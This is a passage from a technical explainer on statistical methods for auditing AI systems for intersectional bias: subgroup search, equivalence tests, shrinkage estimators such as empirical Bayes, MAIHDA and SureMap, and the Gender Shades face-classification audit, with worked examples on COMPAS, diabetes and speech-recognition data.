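If the largest scaled error is at most t, all the others are too. In large samples, all the bounds are therefore correct together 95% of the time. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, which Bonferroni ignores. A chance error in the figures for Black women partly carries over to the figures for all women, so the two errors are not independent.

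Estimates for small groups vary the most, so without the scale, the smallest group would determine a very wide margin for every group. Cherian and Candès choose a scale that makes the margin shrink with the square root of group size, as usual, but only for groups with at least 1% of the records. Below that share, the bootstrap is unreliable, and the margin grows much faster. A group with 0.5% of the records has a margin four times as wide as that of a group with 1%, instead of the 1.4 times that the square root would give.

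The guarantee holds only approximately in small samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the bounds were correct in 81% of trials with 200 records and in 88% with 1,600. An auditor with a few hundred records should therefore treat the bounds as somewhat too narrow.

Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the younger ones, which an audit by race alone would have missed. The company behind COMPAS had argued that it was fairer to compare how often people rated high-risk go on to reoffend. On that measure, the only groups flagged for unusually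 low rates were women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Testing every group becomes impractical when there are billions of combinations. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, developed a search method called Conditional Bias Scan. It extends the work of Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, who searched for the subgroup whose predicted risks differed most from its actual outcomes. The newer method compares a subgroup of a protected class with the equivalent subgroup outside it, such as Black men with other men. It has four steps:

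1. Choose a protected class and a measure, such as the false positive rate for Black defendants.
2. Estimate what the model would have done with each member of the class if membership made no difference. The estimate comes from people outside the class, with more weight on those who resemble its members.
3. Search for the subgroup whose actual results depart most from these estimates.
4. Check whether the departure is larger than a search of unbiased data would produce.

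The search starts from a random subgroup and changes one attribute at a time to improve the score. With 12 nationalities, there are 4,095 possible sets to include, but a mathematical property of the score lets the computer find the best one after checking only 12. The search continues until no change to a single attribute improves the score, then starts again from another random subgroup. These restarts make the search likely, but not certain, to find the worst subgroup.

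In step 4, a permutation test accounts for the search itself by comparing the winning score with the highest scores from searches of data without bias. Even a finding that looks bad in isolation is not significant if those searches regularly turn up a subgroup with an equally high score by chance.

The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a biased process explains the decisions than an unbiased one does. It gives one way to compare ten people whose selection rate is 40 points below average with 2,000 people whose rate is 5 points below. If the expected rate is 50% for everyone, the ten people score 3.7 and the 2,000 score 10.0, so the search returns the larger group. Even if the company rejected all ten, they would score only 6.9. The resolution limit therefore applies to searches too, because a small subgroup can rank below a larger one no matter how badly its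 members are treated.

To test the scan, Boxer and colleagues created 100 datasets from the COMPAS records, with artificial outcomes and a bias planted in one random subgroup of each. They measured success as the number of people in both the planted and the detected subgroup, divided by the number in at least one of them. All four versions of the scan did better than two rival methods, one of them from Kearns and colleagues. The advantage largely disappeared when the bias affected the whole protected class, so the scan was most useful for narrower subgroups.

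The comparison somewhat favoured the scan, because the planted subgroups were combinations of attribute values, which is what it searches for. The success measure also reflects how accurately a method locates a bias, not its statistical power, which is how often it raises a correct alarm. The versions that compare error rates responded to differences in actual reoffending rates even when the predictions were well calibrated. Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on the definition of fairness.

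On the real COMPAS data, the scan picked out Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black men and 19% of other men high-risk. For both sexes together, the figures were 42% and 20%, so the intersection added only about three points to an already large gap. The scan also found that men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and risk scores. The scores were well calibrated between the two age groups overall, so a comparison by age alone would have missed this. The 2026 version of the paper adds a case study in which the scan found significant biases in a model trained on German credit data.

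### Counting only the certified part of a gap

A significance test gives a yes or no, which is little help in comparing two models that both have significant gaps. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval. A gap of 25 points with an interval from 20 to 30 has an excess of 20 points, and any gap whose interval includes zero has an excess of zero. The auditor averages the excess over all groups to get one score for the model.

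The score depends heavily on how much data each group has, because the same true gap is far more likely to be significant in a larger group. In a simulation with a true gap of 15 points, the average excess was 7.4 points for groups with 150 to 300 actual positives and 2.0 points for groups with 30 to 45. It was 3.5 points for groups with only five to eight, probably because chance produced some very large observed gaps. Groups with no true gap averaged 0.9 points. The score reduces the influence of noise but does not remove it, so it is unsuitable for ranking small groups by how badly a model treats them.

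Significant excess also has the same incentive problem as the optimist's test. A company can lower its score by collecting less data, because wider intervals are more likely to include zero. In the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 records, an average of 0.3 of about 31 groups had a significant gap in true positive rates after a correction for multiple testing. In the larger Adult dataset, 61 of about 221 did. The difference may reflect the amount of data as much as the fairness of the models, so an auditor should not use these figures to compare the models.

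### Equivalence tests

Most of these methods face two related objections. A nonsignificant result is not evidence of fairness, and in a very large group even a trivial gap is significant. If an agency approves 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, the gap is 2.2 standard errors, which is significant, although the impact ratio is 0.99. A test of whether the gap is exactly zero therefore tends to flag gaps in large groups but not in small ones.

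An equivalence test addresses both objections by starting from a tolerance, the largest gap the auditor will accept. The auditor applies the pessimist's approach to gaps between groups, presuming that the true gap is larger than the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and calls the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The level is 90% because the auditor runs a 5% test at each end, one to rule out a large disadvantage and one to rule out a large advantage.

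The same interval can also show that a gap exceeds the tolerance. The table uses a tolerance of 10 points and compares five cells with a very large group whose selection rate is 50%.

| People in the cell | Selection rate | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Different from zero at the 5% level? | Verdict with a 10-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | −10.3 to 10.3 | No | Unresolved |
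| 400 | 48% | −6.1 to 2.1 | No | Within tolerance |
| 10,000 | 48.5% | −2.3 to −0.7 | Yes | Within tolerance |
| 100 | 38% | −20.0 to −4.0 | Yes | Unresolved |
| 200 | 25% | −30.0 to −20.0 | Yes | Beyond tolerance |

An ordinary test gives the same result for the first two cells, because neither differs significantly from the large group, but only the cell of 400 provides good evidence of similar treatment. The test also flags the cell of 10,000, where the gap is real but small.

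Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If two equal-sized groups both have a true selection rate of 50%, an auditor needs about 430 people in each for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 10 points of each other, and about 1,700 in each for 5 points. If the comparison group is very large and has a rate of 50%, a subgroup with the same observed rate needs at least 68 people to pass at a tolerance of 10 points. Cherian and Candès extend their bounds to certify that many groups are within a tolerance at once, which requires still more data.

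The tolerance is an ethical or legal choice, and auditors should make it before they see the results. A tolerance in percentage points can mislead when selection is rare. If most applicants have a 10% chance of selection, a tolerance of 5 points would allow an employer to select a group half as often as everyone else. Setting the tolerance as an impact ratio of 0.8 avoids this problem, but it requires much larger groups when few applicants succeed.

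For the smallest cells, an equivalence test will nearly always return "unresolved". This is more accurate than a pass, but it does not protect people the system may be harming. If an auditor suspects harm in such a cell, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining the decision process, including which features the system uses, how a protected attribute could influence the outcome, and the organisation's records of its practice. For example, a rule that rejects anyone with a gap in employment could give an auditor reason to suspect harm to mothers from a small ethnic group, even if only six of them applied.

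## Estimates that borrow information from related groups

When a test on a small cell is inconclusive, the auditor still lacks a usable estimate of how the system treats people in that cell. Records about other people can help. If a system makes few mistakes about women and few about people over 80, it probably makes few about women over 80, even if the audit data include only a handful of them. Shrinkage uses such records to move a noisy cell estimate towards a value supported by more data.

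### Why a biased estimate can be closer to the truth

The rate observed in a cell is an unbiased estimate, which means that its errors average out to zero over repeated samples. Any one estimate can still be far off. The mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The error in an unbiased estimate comes only from variance, which is large in a small cell. An auditor who accepts a little bias can often remove much more variance.

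Suppose a system has an overall error rate of 20%, and the true error rates of its cells have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In one cell of 16 people, the system makes eight mistakes, an observed rate of 50%. At an error rate of about 20%, the sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8/16, or 0.01, so the observed rate in a cell of this size typically differs from the true rate by 10 points. The overall rate typically differs from a cell's true rate by only 5 points, so it is a better estimate for this cell than the observed 50%.

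A weighted average of the two is better still. If w is the weight on the observed rate, then across cells of this size

mean squared error = (1 − w)² × 0.0025 + w² × 0.01

The first term is the squared bias from ignoring part of the real differences between cells, and the second is the variance. Their sum is smallest when

w = between-cell variance / (between-cell variance + sampling variance)

In this case, w = 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%. The larger the cell, the larger w is.

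| People in the cell, all with 50% observed errors | Weight on the cell's own rate | Estimate | Typical error of the observed rate | Typical error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 26% | 10.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 64 | 0.50 | 35% | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 160 | 0.71 | 41% | 3.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 640 | 0.91 | 47% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

Most of the improvement in the cell of 16 comes from disregarding the cell's own data, since the overall rate alone would have been off by only 5 points.

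This method is called empirical Bayes because the auditor estimates the overall rate and the between-cell variance from the audit data instead of choosing a prior beforehand. When the cells are equal in size, Herlihy and colleagues' formula for the between-cell variance gives the same result as Lum and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the squared standard error from the observed variance. If the estimated variance is zero or less, the auditor uses the overall rate as the estimate for every cell.

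The James–Stein estimator, from 1961, moves every cell towards the overall rate by the same proportion. In the earlier example of ten cells of 25 people with identical true rates, chance alone typically spread the observed rates from 35% to 65%. With typical scatter, the version that Herlihy and colleagues tested would narrow that range to about 47% to 53%, and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest would rise from 0.53 to 0.88.

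In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) note that the original James–Stein estimator has a lower mean squared error than separate estimates, whatever the true values are. That guarantee covers the total error over all groups, so the estimate for one group can still get worse. They also object that shrinking every group's estimate by the same proportion makes little sense when some groups have much more data than others.

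### Structured regression

Moving every cell towards the overall rate ignores what the auditor knows about related groups. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues builds a more specific target for each cell. For Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data, it is roughly

estimated rate = baseline + Hispanic effect + female effect + over-80 effect + this cell's own effect

The model has ten indicators for single attributes (four racial categories, four age bands and two sexes) and 32 more, one for each cell. It can also include features unrelated to the protected attributes, such as a cell's average number of hospital stays in the previous year. Because every cell has its own effect, the model can reproduce any pattern of rates, including one in which a single cell has a far worse rate than its race, age and sex would separately predict.

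A computer chooses the effects that minimise

Σ (estimated rate − observed rate)² / sampling variance + λ × Σ |effect|

where the first sum runs over cells and the second over effects. Dividing by the sampling variance makes a mismatch in a cell of 600 people count a hundred times as much as the same mismatch in a cell of six. The second sum is the lasso penalty, which charges for every effect in proportion to its size and sets many of them to exactly zero.

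The number λ sets how strongly the model penalizes effects. At zero, there is no penalty, and the model returns the separate estimate for every cell. When λ is very high, all effects shrink to zero and every cell gets the same weighted average. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by cross-validation, fitting the model on nine-tenths of the records, checking it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

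With the other effects held fixed, the penalty reduces a cell's own effect by λ/2 times the cell's sampling variance, or to zero if the effect is smaller than that. For example, the cell of 16 has a sampling variance of 0.01. If its observed rate is 30 points above what its attributes predict and λ is 40, the penalty reduces its effect by 20 points, to 10. With 160 people in the cell, the reduction would be only 2 points. A small cell must therefore depart very far from the pattern before the model estimates a nonzero effect for it.

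The sampling variances are hard to estimate in small cells. Herlihy and colleagues assume that each variance equals a common number divided by the cell's size, and they estimate that number from all the cells together. This also improved the ordinary intervals around separate estimates, which contained the true value much less often than they should have when they were based on each cell's own variance.

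Intervals for the regression need an extra step because the usual formula accounts only for variance, and the lasso estimates are biased by design. The researchers first run the lasso to select effects. They then fit a second regression that penalises only the effects the lasso left out, and use a bootstrap to measure how much this second regression's estimates vary.

### Results on diabetes patients and speech recognition

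To check these estimates against true values, Herlihy and colleagues treated a large dataset as a whole population. They trained a model on a quarter of the records from 130 US hospitals to predict whether a diabetes patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They calculated the true rates from the other 73,988 admissions, then drew 20 audit samples of 5,000 from the same admissions. In each sample, they estimated six measures for all 32 cells, including the selection rate, accuracy and both error rates.

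Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than separate estimates, especially in cells of 25 people or fewer. The three performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best in small cells and empirical Bayes was marginally better in large ones. On these data, structured regression's more elaborate target added little accuracy over simple shrinkage towards the overall rate.

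Herlihy and colleagues also tested model-based metrics, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2021. This method models the scores a system gives to people with particular attributes and outcomes, then calculates selection and error rates from the modelled scores. It was less accurate than the other three methods, and its intervals were so narrow that they missed the true value far too often. The comparison put it at somewhat of a disadvantage because they left out the 32 cell indicators, so the method had no separate term for a cell that departed from the general pattern.

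The intervals from structured regression contained the true value about as often as they should have, and were up to 20% narrower than the intervals around separate estimates. An auditor would need about 56% more people to narrow a separate estimate's interval by 20%, so at best the method makes the estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 as precise as a separate estimate from about nine. The coverage figure is an average over all the cells, which can hide poor coverage in an unusual cell.

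The speech-recognition experiment used recordings of Black and white speakers, transcribed by systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. It measured word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Black men had the highest rate, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Structured regression kept this order but lowered the estimate for Black men and raised the estimate for white women.

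The data contained 4,282 snippets of speech but only 105 speakers, an average of 41 snippets each. Snippets from one person tend to have similar error rates, so 41 snippets from one person carry much less information than one snippet from each of 41 people. When the researchers averaged each speaker's snippets and analysed the 105 averages, the intervals became much wider and the estimates moved further towards the middle. Auditors of hiring systems face the same problem if one applicant applies for many jobs.

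### Testing whether harm is more than additive

Structured regression separates the effects of single attributes from the effect of a particular combination. Auditors can use it to examine a question close to Crenshaw's, whether the harm to Black women exceeds the sum of the effects of race and gender. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10% for white men, 15% for white women and 18% for Black men. Being a woman adds 5 points and being Black adds 8, so the additive prediction for Black women is 23%. If their true rate is 30%, it exceeds the prediction by 7 points.

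Herlihy and colleagues test for such an excess by fitting two regressions without a penalty. The first contains only effects for single attributes, and the second adds effects for combinations of attributes, called interactions. They then use an F-test to check whether the interactions improve the fit by more than chance would. The test must exclude the full set of cell indicators, because it would fit every observed rate perfectly.

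An excess is much harder to detect than an ordinary gap. Its estimate combines four observed rates, and all four contribute sampling error:

excess = Black women − Black men − white women + white men

With equal-sized cells, an auditor would need about 920 people per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point excess, but only about 59 per cell for the same chance of detecting the 20-point gap between Black women and white men.

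The size of the excess also depends on the scale. White women have 1.5 times the error rate of white men, and Black men 1.8 times. Multiplying white men's error rate by both ratios gives a predicted rate of 27% for Black women, which leaves an excess of 3 points instead of 7. An auditor who reports more-than-additive harm should therefore say whether the effects were added in percentage points or on another scale.

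In the speech data, the result depended on the unit of analysis. When the test used snippets, it supported an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. When it used speakers, race and gender each mattered, but the interaction was no longer significant. Herlihy and colleagues accept the second analysis and conclude only that the data support additive harm, not that there is no interaction.

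For the diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues first tested whether race, age and gender mattered. These attributes helped to explain differences in selection rates, false positive rates and accuracy, even after the researchers accounted for clinical features. For false negative rates, adding the three attributes gave a p-value of 0.47, but the intervals for most cells were wide and overlapping, so this is not evidence that the rates are equal. The researchers call the sample too small to settle the question.

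The tests were also run on artificial outcomes with known causes. The interaction test correctly gave a p-value of 0.002 when age and race interacted and 0.089 when their effects only added up. But it also gave a highly significant result when only the number of diagnoses affected the outcome. An auditor who added features one at a time would have stopped before reaching this false alarm, because neither age nor race had improved the fit on its own.

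### Bayesian models of intersectional fairness

Structured regression estimates one rate per cell. A single figure for the whole system, such as the ε of differential fairness, is harder to estimate because ε depends on the most extreme cells. Foulds and colleagues estimate the cell rates with a Bayesian model and calculate ε from the results.

Their preferred model is a hierarchical logistic regression. It models the log-odds of each rate p, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 1. An ordinary logistic regression predicts each cell's log-odds by adding up effects for single attributes. The hierarchical version assumes that each cell's log-odds are drawn from a bell curve centred on that prediction, and it estimates the curve's width from the data. The fewer records a cell has, the more the model pulls its estimate towards the prediction.

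To test the models, the researchers estimated ε from 1% of the Adult census data and 1% of the COMPAS data, then compared the results with estimates from the full datasets. The table shows the average error in ε.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Observed rates with smoothing | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian naive Bayes | 1.61 | 2.08 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |
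| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |

An error of 2.11 in ε means the largest ratio between cells is wrong by a factor of about eight. The hierarchical model's error of 0.34 corresponds to a factor of 1.4. On the COMPAS data, ordinary logistic regression did better, even though it cannot account for exceptional cells. Two of the Bayesian models did worse on those data than the observed rates, so borrowing information helps only if the model fits the cells reasonably well. The benchmark also favoured models that agreed with the others, because it was the median of all the models' estimates from the full data.

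Foulds and colleagues then compared the COMPAS ratings with records of who reoffended. Under the hierarchical model, the most likely estimate of ε was about 0.5 higher for the ratings than for the records, with the middle half of the posterior for this difference between 0.35 and 0.65. A difference of 0.5 means that the largest ratio between cells was about 1.6 times as great in the ratings as in the outcomes. Under every model they tried, ε was more likely than not to be higher for the ratings.

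Morina and colleagues consider this approach elegant but slow and hard to tune, and propose a simpler one. They give each cell its own Beta distribution, draw thousands of sets of plausible rates from these distributions, calculate ε for each set and average the results. They tested this in a simulation with six cells, one of which held only 5% of the records, and a true ε of 2.94. Their Bayesian estimate had a lower mean squared error than smoothed rates or a bootstrap at every sample size. For small datasets, the bootstrap was slightly worse than the smoothed rates, probably because some of its samples contained nobody from the sparse cell.

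This method accounts for uncertainty but does not borrow information from other cells. On the Adult data, the audit estimated ε for false positive rates at about 8.1, which would mean that one cell's rate was more than 3,000 times another's. A ratio that large is much more likely to come from a cell with few or no observed false positives than from a real difference. A model that used data from related groups would probably have given a more believable estimate.

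### Multilevel models in epidemiology

Public health researchers have worked on the same problem using a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). Evans first proposed applying it to intersectional subgroups in 2015. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do this.

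Their example uses artificial data on the blood sugar of 33,000 people. Sex, race, education, income and age define 384 cells, of which 37 have fewer than ten people. The analysis has two steps:

1. Fit a model with one overall average and a random departure for each cell. This is the same shrinkage as in empirical Bayes.
2. Add effects for the single attributes. Each cell's departure now measures how far it differs from the sum of those effects.

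In the first step, the observed cell averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 units, and the shrunken averages ranged from 34.2 to 48.1. The second step describes all 384 cells with 13 coefficients and one between-cell variance, whereas a regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients.

Comparing the two models shows how much of the inequality is additive. If adding the single attributes to the model reduces the between-cell variance from 25 to 5, those attributes account for 80% of the variance and interactions for the other 20%. These percentages can obscure harm confined to one cell, because a single cell that is 20 units worse than its attributes predict adds only about 1 to the variance across 384 cells.

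*Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) compared MAIHDA with other methods on simulated yes-or-no outcomes in 192 cells. With 2,000 or 5,000 people in total, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the methods that allow for interactions, and separate estimates were among the worst. But MAIHDA did no better than a regression with single-attribute effects alone, even though the simulated data included interactions. With 2,000 people, each cell had only about ten, too few to show which cells were exceptions. With 50,000 or more, most methods that allowed for interactions beat the simple regression.

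The choice of method can substantially change estimates from real data. Mahendran and colleagues estimated the prevalence of high blood pressure from a US survey of 9,576 people divided into 60 cells. For Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line, the simple regression gave 76.5% and MAIHDA gave 65.3%. For Hispanic women in the same age group with incomes below the poverty line, the regression gave 50.5% and MAIHDA gave 60.3%. The true figures are unknown, so we cannot tell which method was closer.

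Dividing a sample into more cells does not seem to inflate MAIHDA's main summary, the share of all variation that lies between cells. In a survey of more than 42,000 people at European research organisations, *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (Humbert, 2024) found no significant relationship between that share and the number of cells. This is an advantage over the largest gap between cells, which tends to grow as cells are added.

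Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the models. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues question what MAIHDA reveals about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues reply that the concerns are unfounded. In the tutorial, Evans and colleagues write that the absence of a significant interaction neither proves nor disproves that people at an intersection have distinct experiences.

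### Newer methods and what they add

*SureMap* uses the additive structure of MAIHDA but chooses how much to shrink the estimates in a different way. Its model has a separate variance for each attribute and each combination of attributes. Stein's unbiased risk estimate predicts the total error for any setting of these variances, so the auditor can choose the setting with the lowest estimated error without setting records aside.

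Khodak and colleagues found that this method was significantly more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes and Adult data, with the largest gains in small groups. They excluded groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data because they could not establish those groups' true rates, so the tests provide little evidence about the smallest groups. In income data from US states, most of the benefit came from the overall average and the single-attribute effects, and adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

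The method can also combine audits by different customers of the same AI system, who need to share only group sizes and error rates, not individual records. The researchers tested this by treating 50 US states and territories as customers of one income-prediction model. When each had a tenth of its data, borrowing from the others roughly halved the estimation error in a typical state and improved the estimates in all but two. This could be especially useful to small employers that buy the same hiring tool.

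Evidence also comes from drug trials, which researchers sometimes run twice. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites identical late-stage trials in which shrunken estimates for subgroups of patients could predict better than standard ones. The paper also notes that regulatory guidance has proposed such methods. Treatment effects may vary less between groups than an AI system's errors do, so the gains may not fully carry over to bias audits.

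In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested shrinkage on groups of tasks instead of people. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking them towards a common average barely reduced it. Adding information to the model about the questions' past difficulty and how the task types fit into larger categories reduced the error to 5.9 points, and the 95% intervals still contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

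This seems to conflict with the diabetes results, where shrinkage towards a common average worked about as well as any other method. The reason is probably that the task types differed much more from one another than the groups of patients did. Under the formula for w, a common average helps when the real differences between groups are small compared with the sampling error, and does little when they are large. An auditor who expects large differences between cells therefore needs information that predicts them, such as applicants' qualifications in a hiring audit.

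Kawano and colleagues also show why it is hard for auditors to check their choice of method. In ordinary cross-validation, the rates in the held-out records are noisy too, and in their second dataset this made the best method's error look several times larger than it was. Their corrected score removes most of that noise. No such correction is available for records that are unrepresentative in an unknown way. When users' rejected responses were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample, collecting more records did not remove the bias. The same could happen in an audit that relies on complaints.

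Some new measures build shrinkage into the fairness score. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable an AI system's explanations are across subgroups, gives each cell's own result a weight of n/(n + λ). The estimate for the cell of 16 people in the first example follows the same formula, with a λ of 64, which is the sampling variance per person (0.16) divided by the between-cell variance (0.0025). An auditor who can set λ by hand can easily manipulate the result. The estimate for that cell is 35% with a λ of 16 and 21% with a λ of 400. A report should therefore state λ and how the auditor chose it.

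### Whether shrinkage hides the exceptional cell

The main objection to all these methods is that shrinkage makes every subgroup look more like related groups, while intersectional audits are meant to find subgroups that differ from them. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is.

Suppose that 30 cells have 16 people each, and the true error rate is 19% in 29 of them and 50% in the last. The average is 20% and the standard deviation between cells is 5.6 points, much as in the first example. If the auditor estimates the average and standard deviation correctly and observes a rate of 50% in the last cell, empirical Bayes reduces that estimate to 27%. Shrinkage cuts the typical estimation error from about 10 points to 2.5 in the 29 ordinary cells, but raises it from 12.5 points to 23 in the last.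 Average accuracy improves greatly, but the one group that the system harms becomes hard to distinguish from the rest.

Examining confidence intervals as well as estimates, as Khodak and colleagues advise, is generally sensible but does not help here. The empirical Bayes interval for the exceptional cell runs from about 18% to 37%, which excludes the true rate. Even if the system had been wrong about all 16 people, the interval would end at 48%, because the method assumes that true rates follow a bell curve, and a rate of 50% is practically impossible on a curve this narrow.

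Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the observed rate is also unreliable. If the true error rate were 20% in all 30 cells, about one audit in five would still show a rate of 50% or more in at least one cell. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a study that uses MAIHDA, defends shrinkage on the ground that it reduces false positives for small groups. *Non-response in a national health survey in Germany* recommends MAIHDA to researchers who want to err on the side of caution. In a bias audit, such caution favours the company over the people its system may be harming, as the optimist's test does.

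Shrinking towards a better target partly answers the objection. If the system makes more mistakes about women and about Black people, a model with single-attribute effects pulls the estimate for Black women towards a high rate instead of the overall average. Shrinkage then hides only the part of the harm that exceeds the sum of those effects. The method would still flag the employer whose selection rates of 70% and 30% cancelled in every total. The additive target is 50% for all four cells, and each cell is 20 points away from it, so the between-cell variance is large and each cell's own data get a high weight. With only ten people per cell, and an accurate estimate of that variance, the rates would shrink to about 62% and 38%, which still fails the four-fifths rule. The method works well when many cells depart from the additive target, but badly when only one does.

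The lasso preserves a single exceptional effect better than proportional shrinkage does, because it subtracts a fixed amount from a large effect instead of a fixed proportion. It corresponds to a prior that gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve does. Structured regression, which uses the lasso, was nevertheless less accurate on the diabetes and Adult data than *SureMap*, which uses a bell curve. Those comparisons averaged the error over many groups, so a method that is accurate for ordinary groups scores well, and missing one exceptional group barely affects its score.

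Shrinkage may also disadvantage the same people repeatedly. Evans and colleagues warn that if the smallest cells all belong to one minority, it will move that minority's estimates the most. Members of that minority could then look well treated in every cell, mainly because the audit included so few of them.

An auditor can limit these risks by using shrunken estimates to describe the overall pattern and unshrunken data to test any cell named in advance. The report should give both figures for every cell, along with the number of people in it. If a cell of 16 people has an unshrunken figure of 50% and a shrunken one of 26%, readers can tell that the shrunken figure is based mostly on records from people outside the cell, and that the cell is a good place to collect more data.

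## Controlled audits that set group sizes in advance

Auditors can most easily get more data on a small subgroup in a controlled audit. They choose or invent the test cases, so a group that is rare in the population can have as many cases as any other. Precision then depends on how the auditors chose the cases and how similar the cases are to one another.

### Gender Shades

Kong's figures for face-analysis software come from an early audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. In IJB-A, an existing US government image collection, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

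The researchers therefore assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. The table shows the share of faces that each service misclassified.

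| | Share of the benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
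| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's service misclassified about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women, and the 95% interval for that error rate runs from 29% to 41%. For lighter-skinned men, with one error in about 385, the interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 1.5%. Both intervals use the Wilson formula. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found this formula more accurate than the standard one for small samples and extreme rates.

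A gap this large would have been visible even with the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, since eight errors among 22 give an interval from 20% to 57%. The larger group was needed to show that the harm was more than additive. Adding IBM's separate effects of skin type and sex predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women (12.0 + 7.1 − 0.3). The actual rate in the benchmark is 16 percentage points higher, plus or minus about 7. With 22 women, the margin would have been about 20 points, too wide to establish that excess.

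Balancing the cells did not separate skin type from country. Only 3% of the European members had darker skin, and all the lighter-skinned African members were South African. The European photographs also tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were similar in quality to the European ones, and found error rates of 24% to 36% for darker-skinned women. This makes image quality an unlikely explanation for the high error rates, though this check also has small cells. None of the services misclassified any of the roughly 27 lighter-skinned South African women, but zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate as high as 12%.

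In August 2018, a follow-up audit ran the same faces through new versions of the three services. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst subgroups had narrowed from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Because the faces were the same, differences between samples cannot explain the improvement. The companies had not received the benchmark, so they probably had not tuned their software to it. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

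### Equal allocation and reweighting

Buolamwini and Gebru gave their four cells roughly equal sizes. This plan, called equal allocation, saves the most work when groups are rare. In the company with 10,000 applicants, the smallest cell held 0.4% of them. To get 100 people from such a cell, an auditor who samples at random needs about 25,000 records on average, and about 29,000 for a 95% chance of success. An auditor who samples each cell separately needs only 100 records from that cell, or 3,000 for all 30 cells.

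How much this saves depends on whether the auditor knows who belongs to the cell before choosing whom to include. If people reveal their race and age only in a questionnaire, the auditor still has to send it to about 25,000 people, but then has to do the expensive step, such as finding out whether each applicant could have done the job, for only 100 of them.

An equal-sized sample does not resemble the population, so the auditor has to reweight it to estimate an overall rate:

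overall rate = Σ (cell's share of the population × cell's rate)

IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% comes from a benchmark in which more than a fifth of the faces belong to darker-skinned women. In a population with the same mix as IJB-A, where 59% are lighter-skinned men, the same four subgroup error rates would give an overall rate of 5.1%. A company could accurately report the lower figure without improving its classifier.

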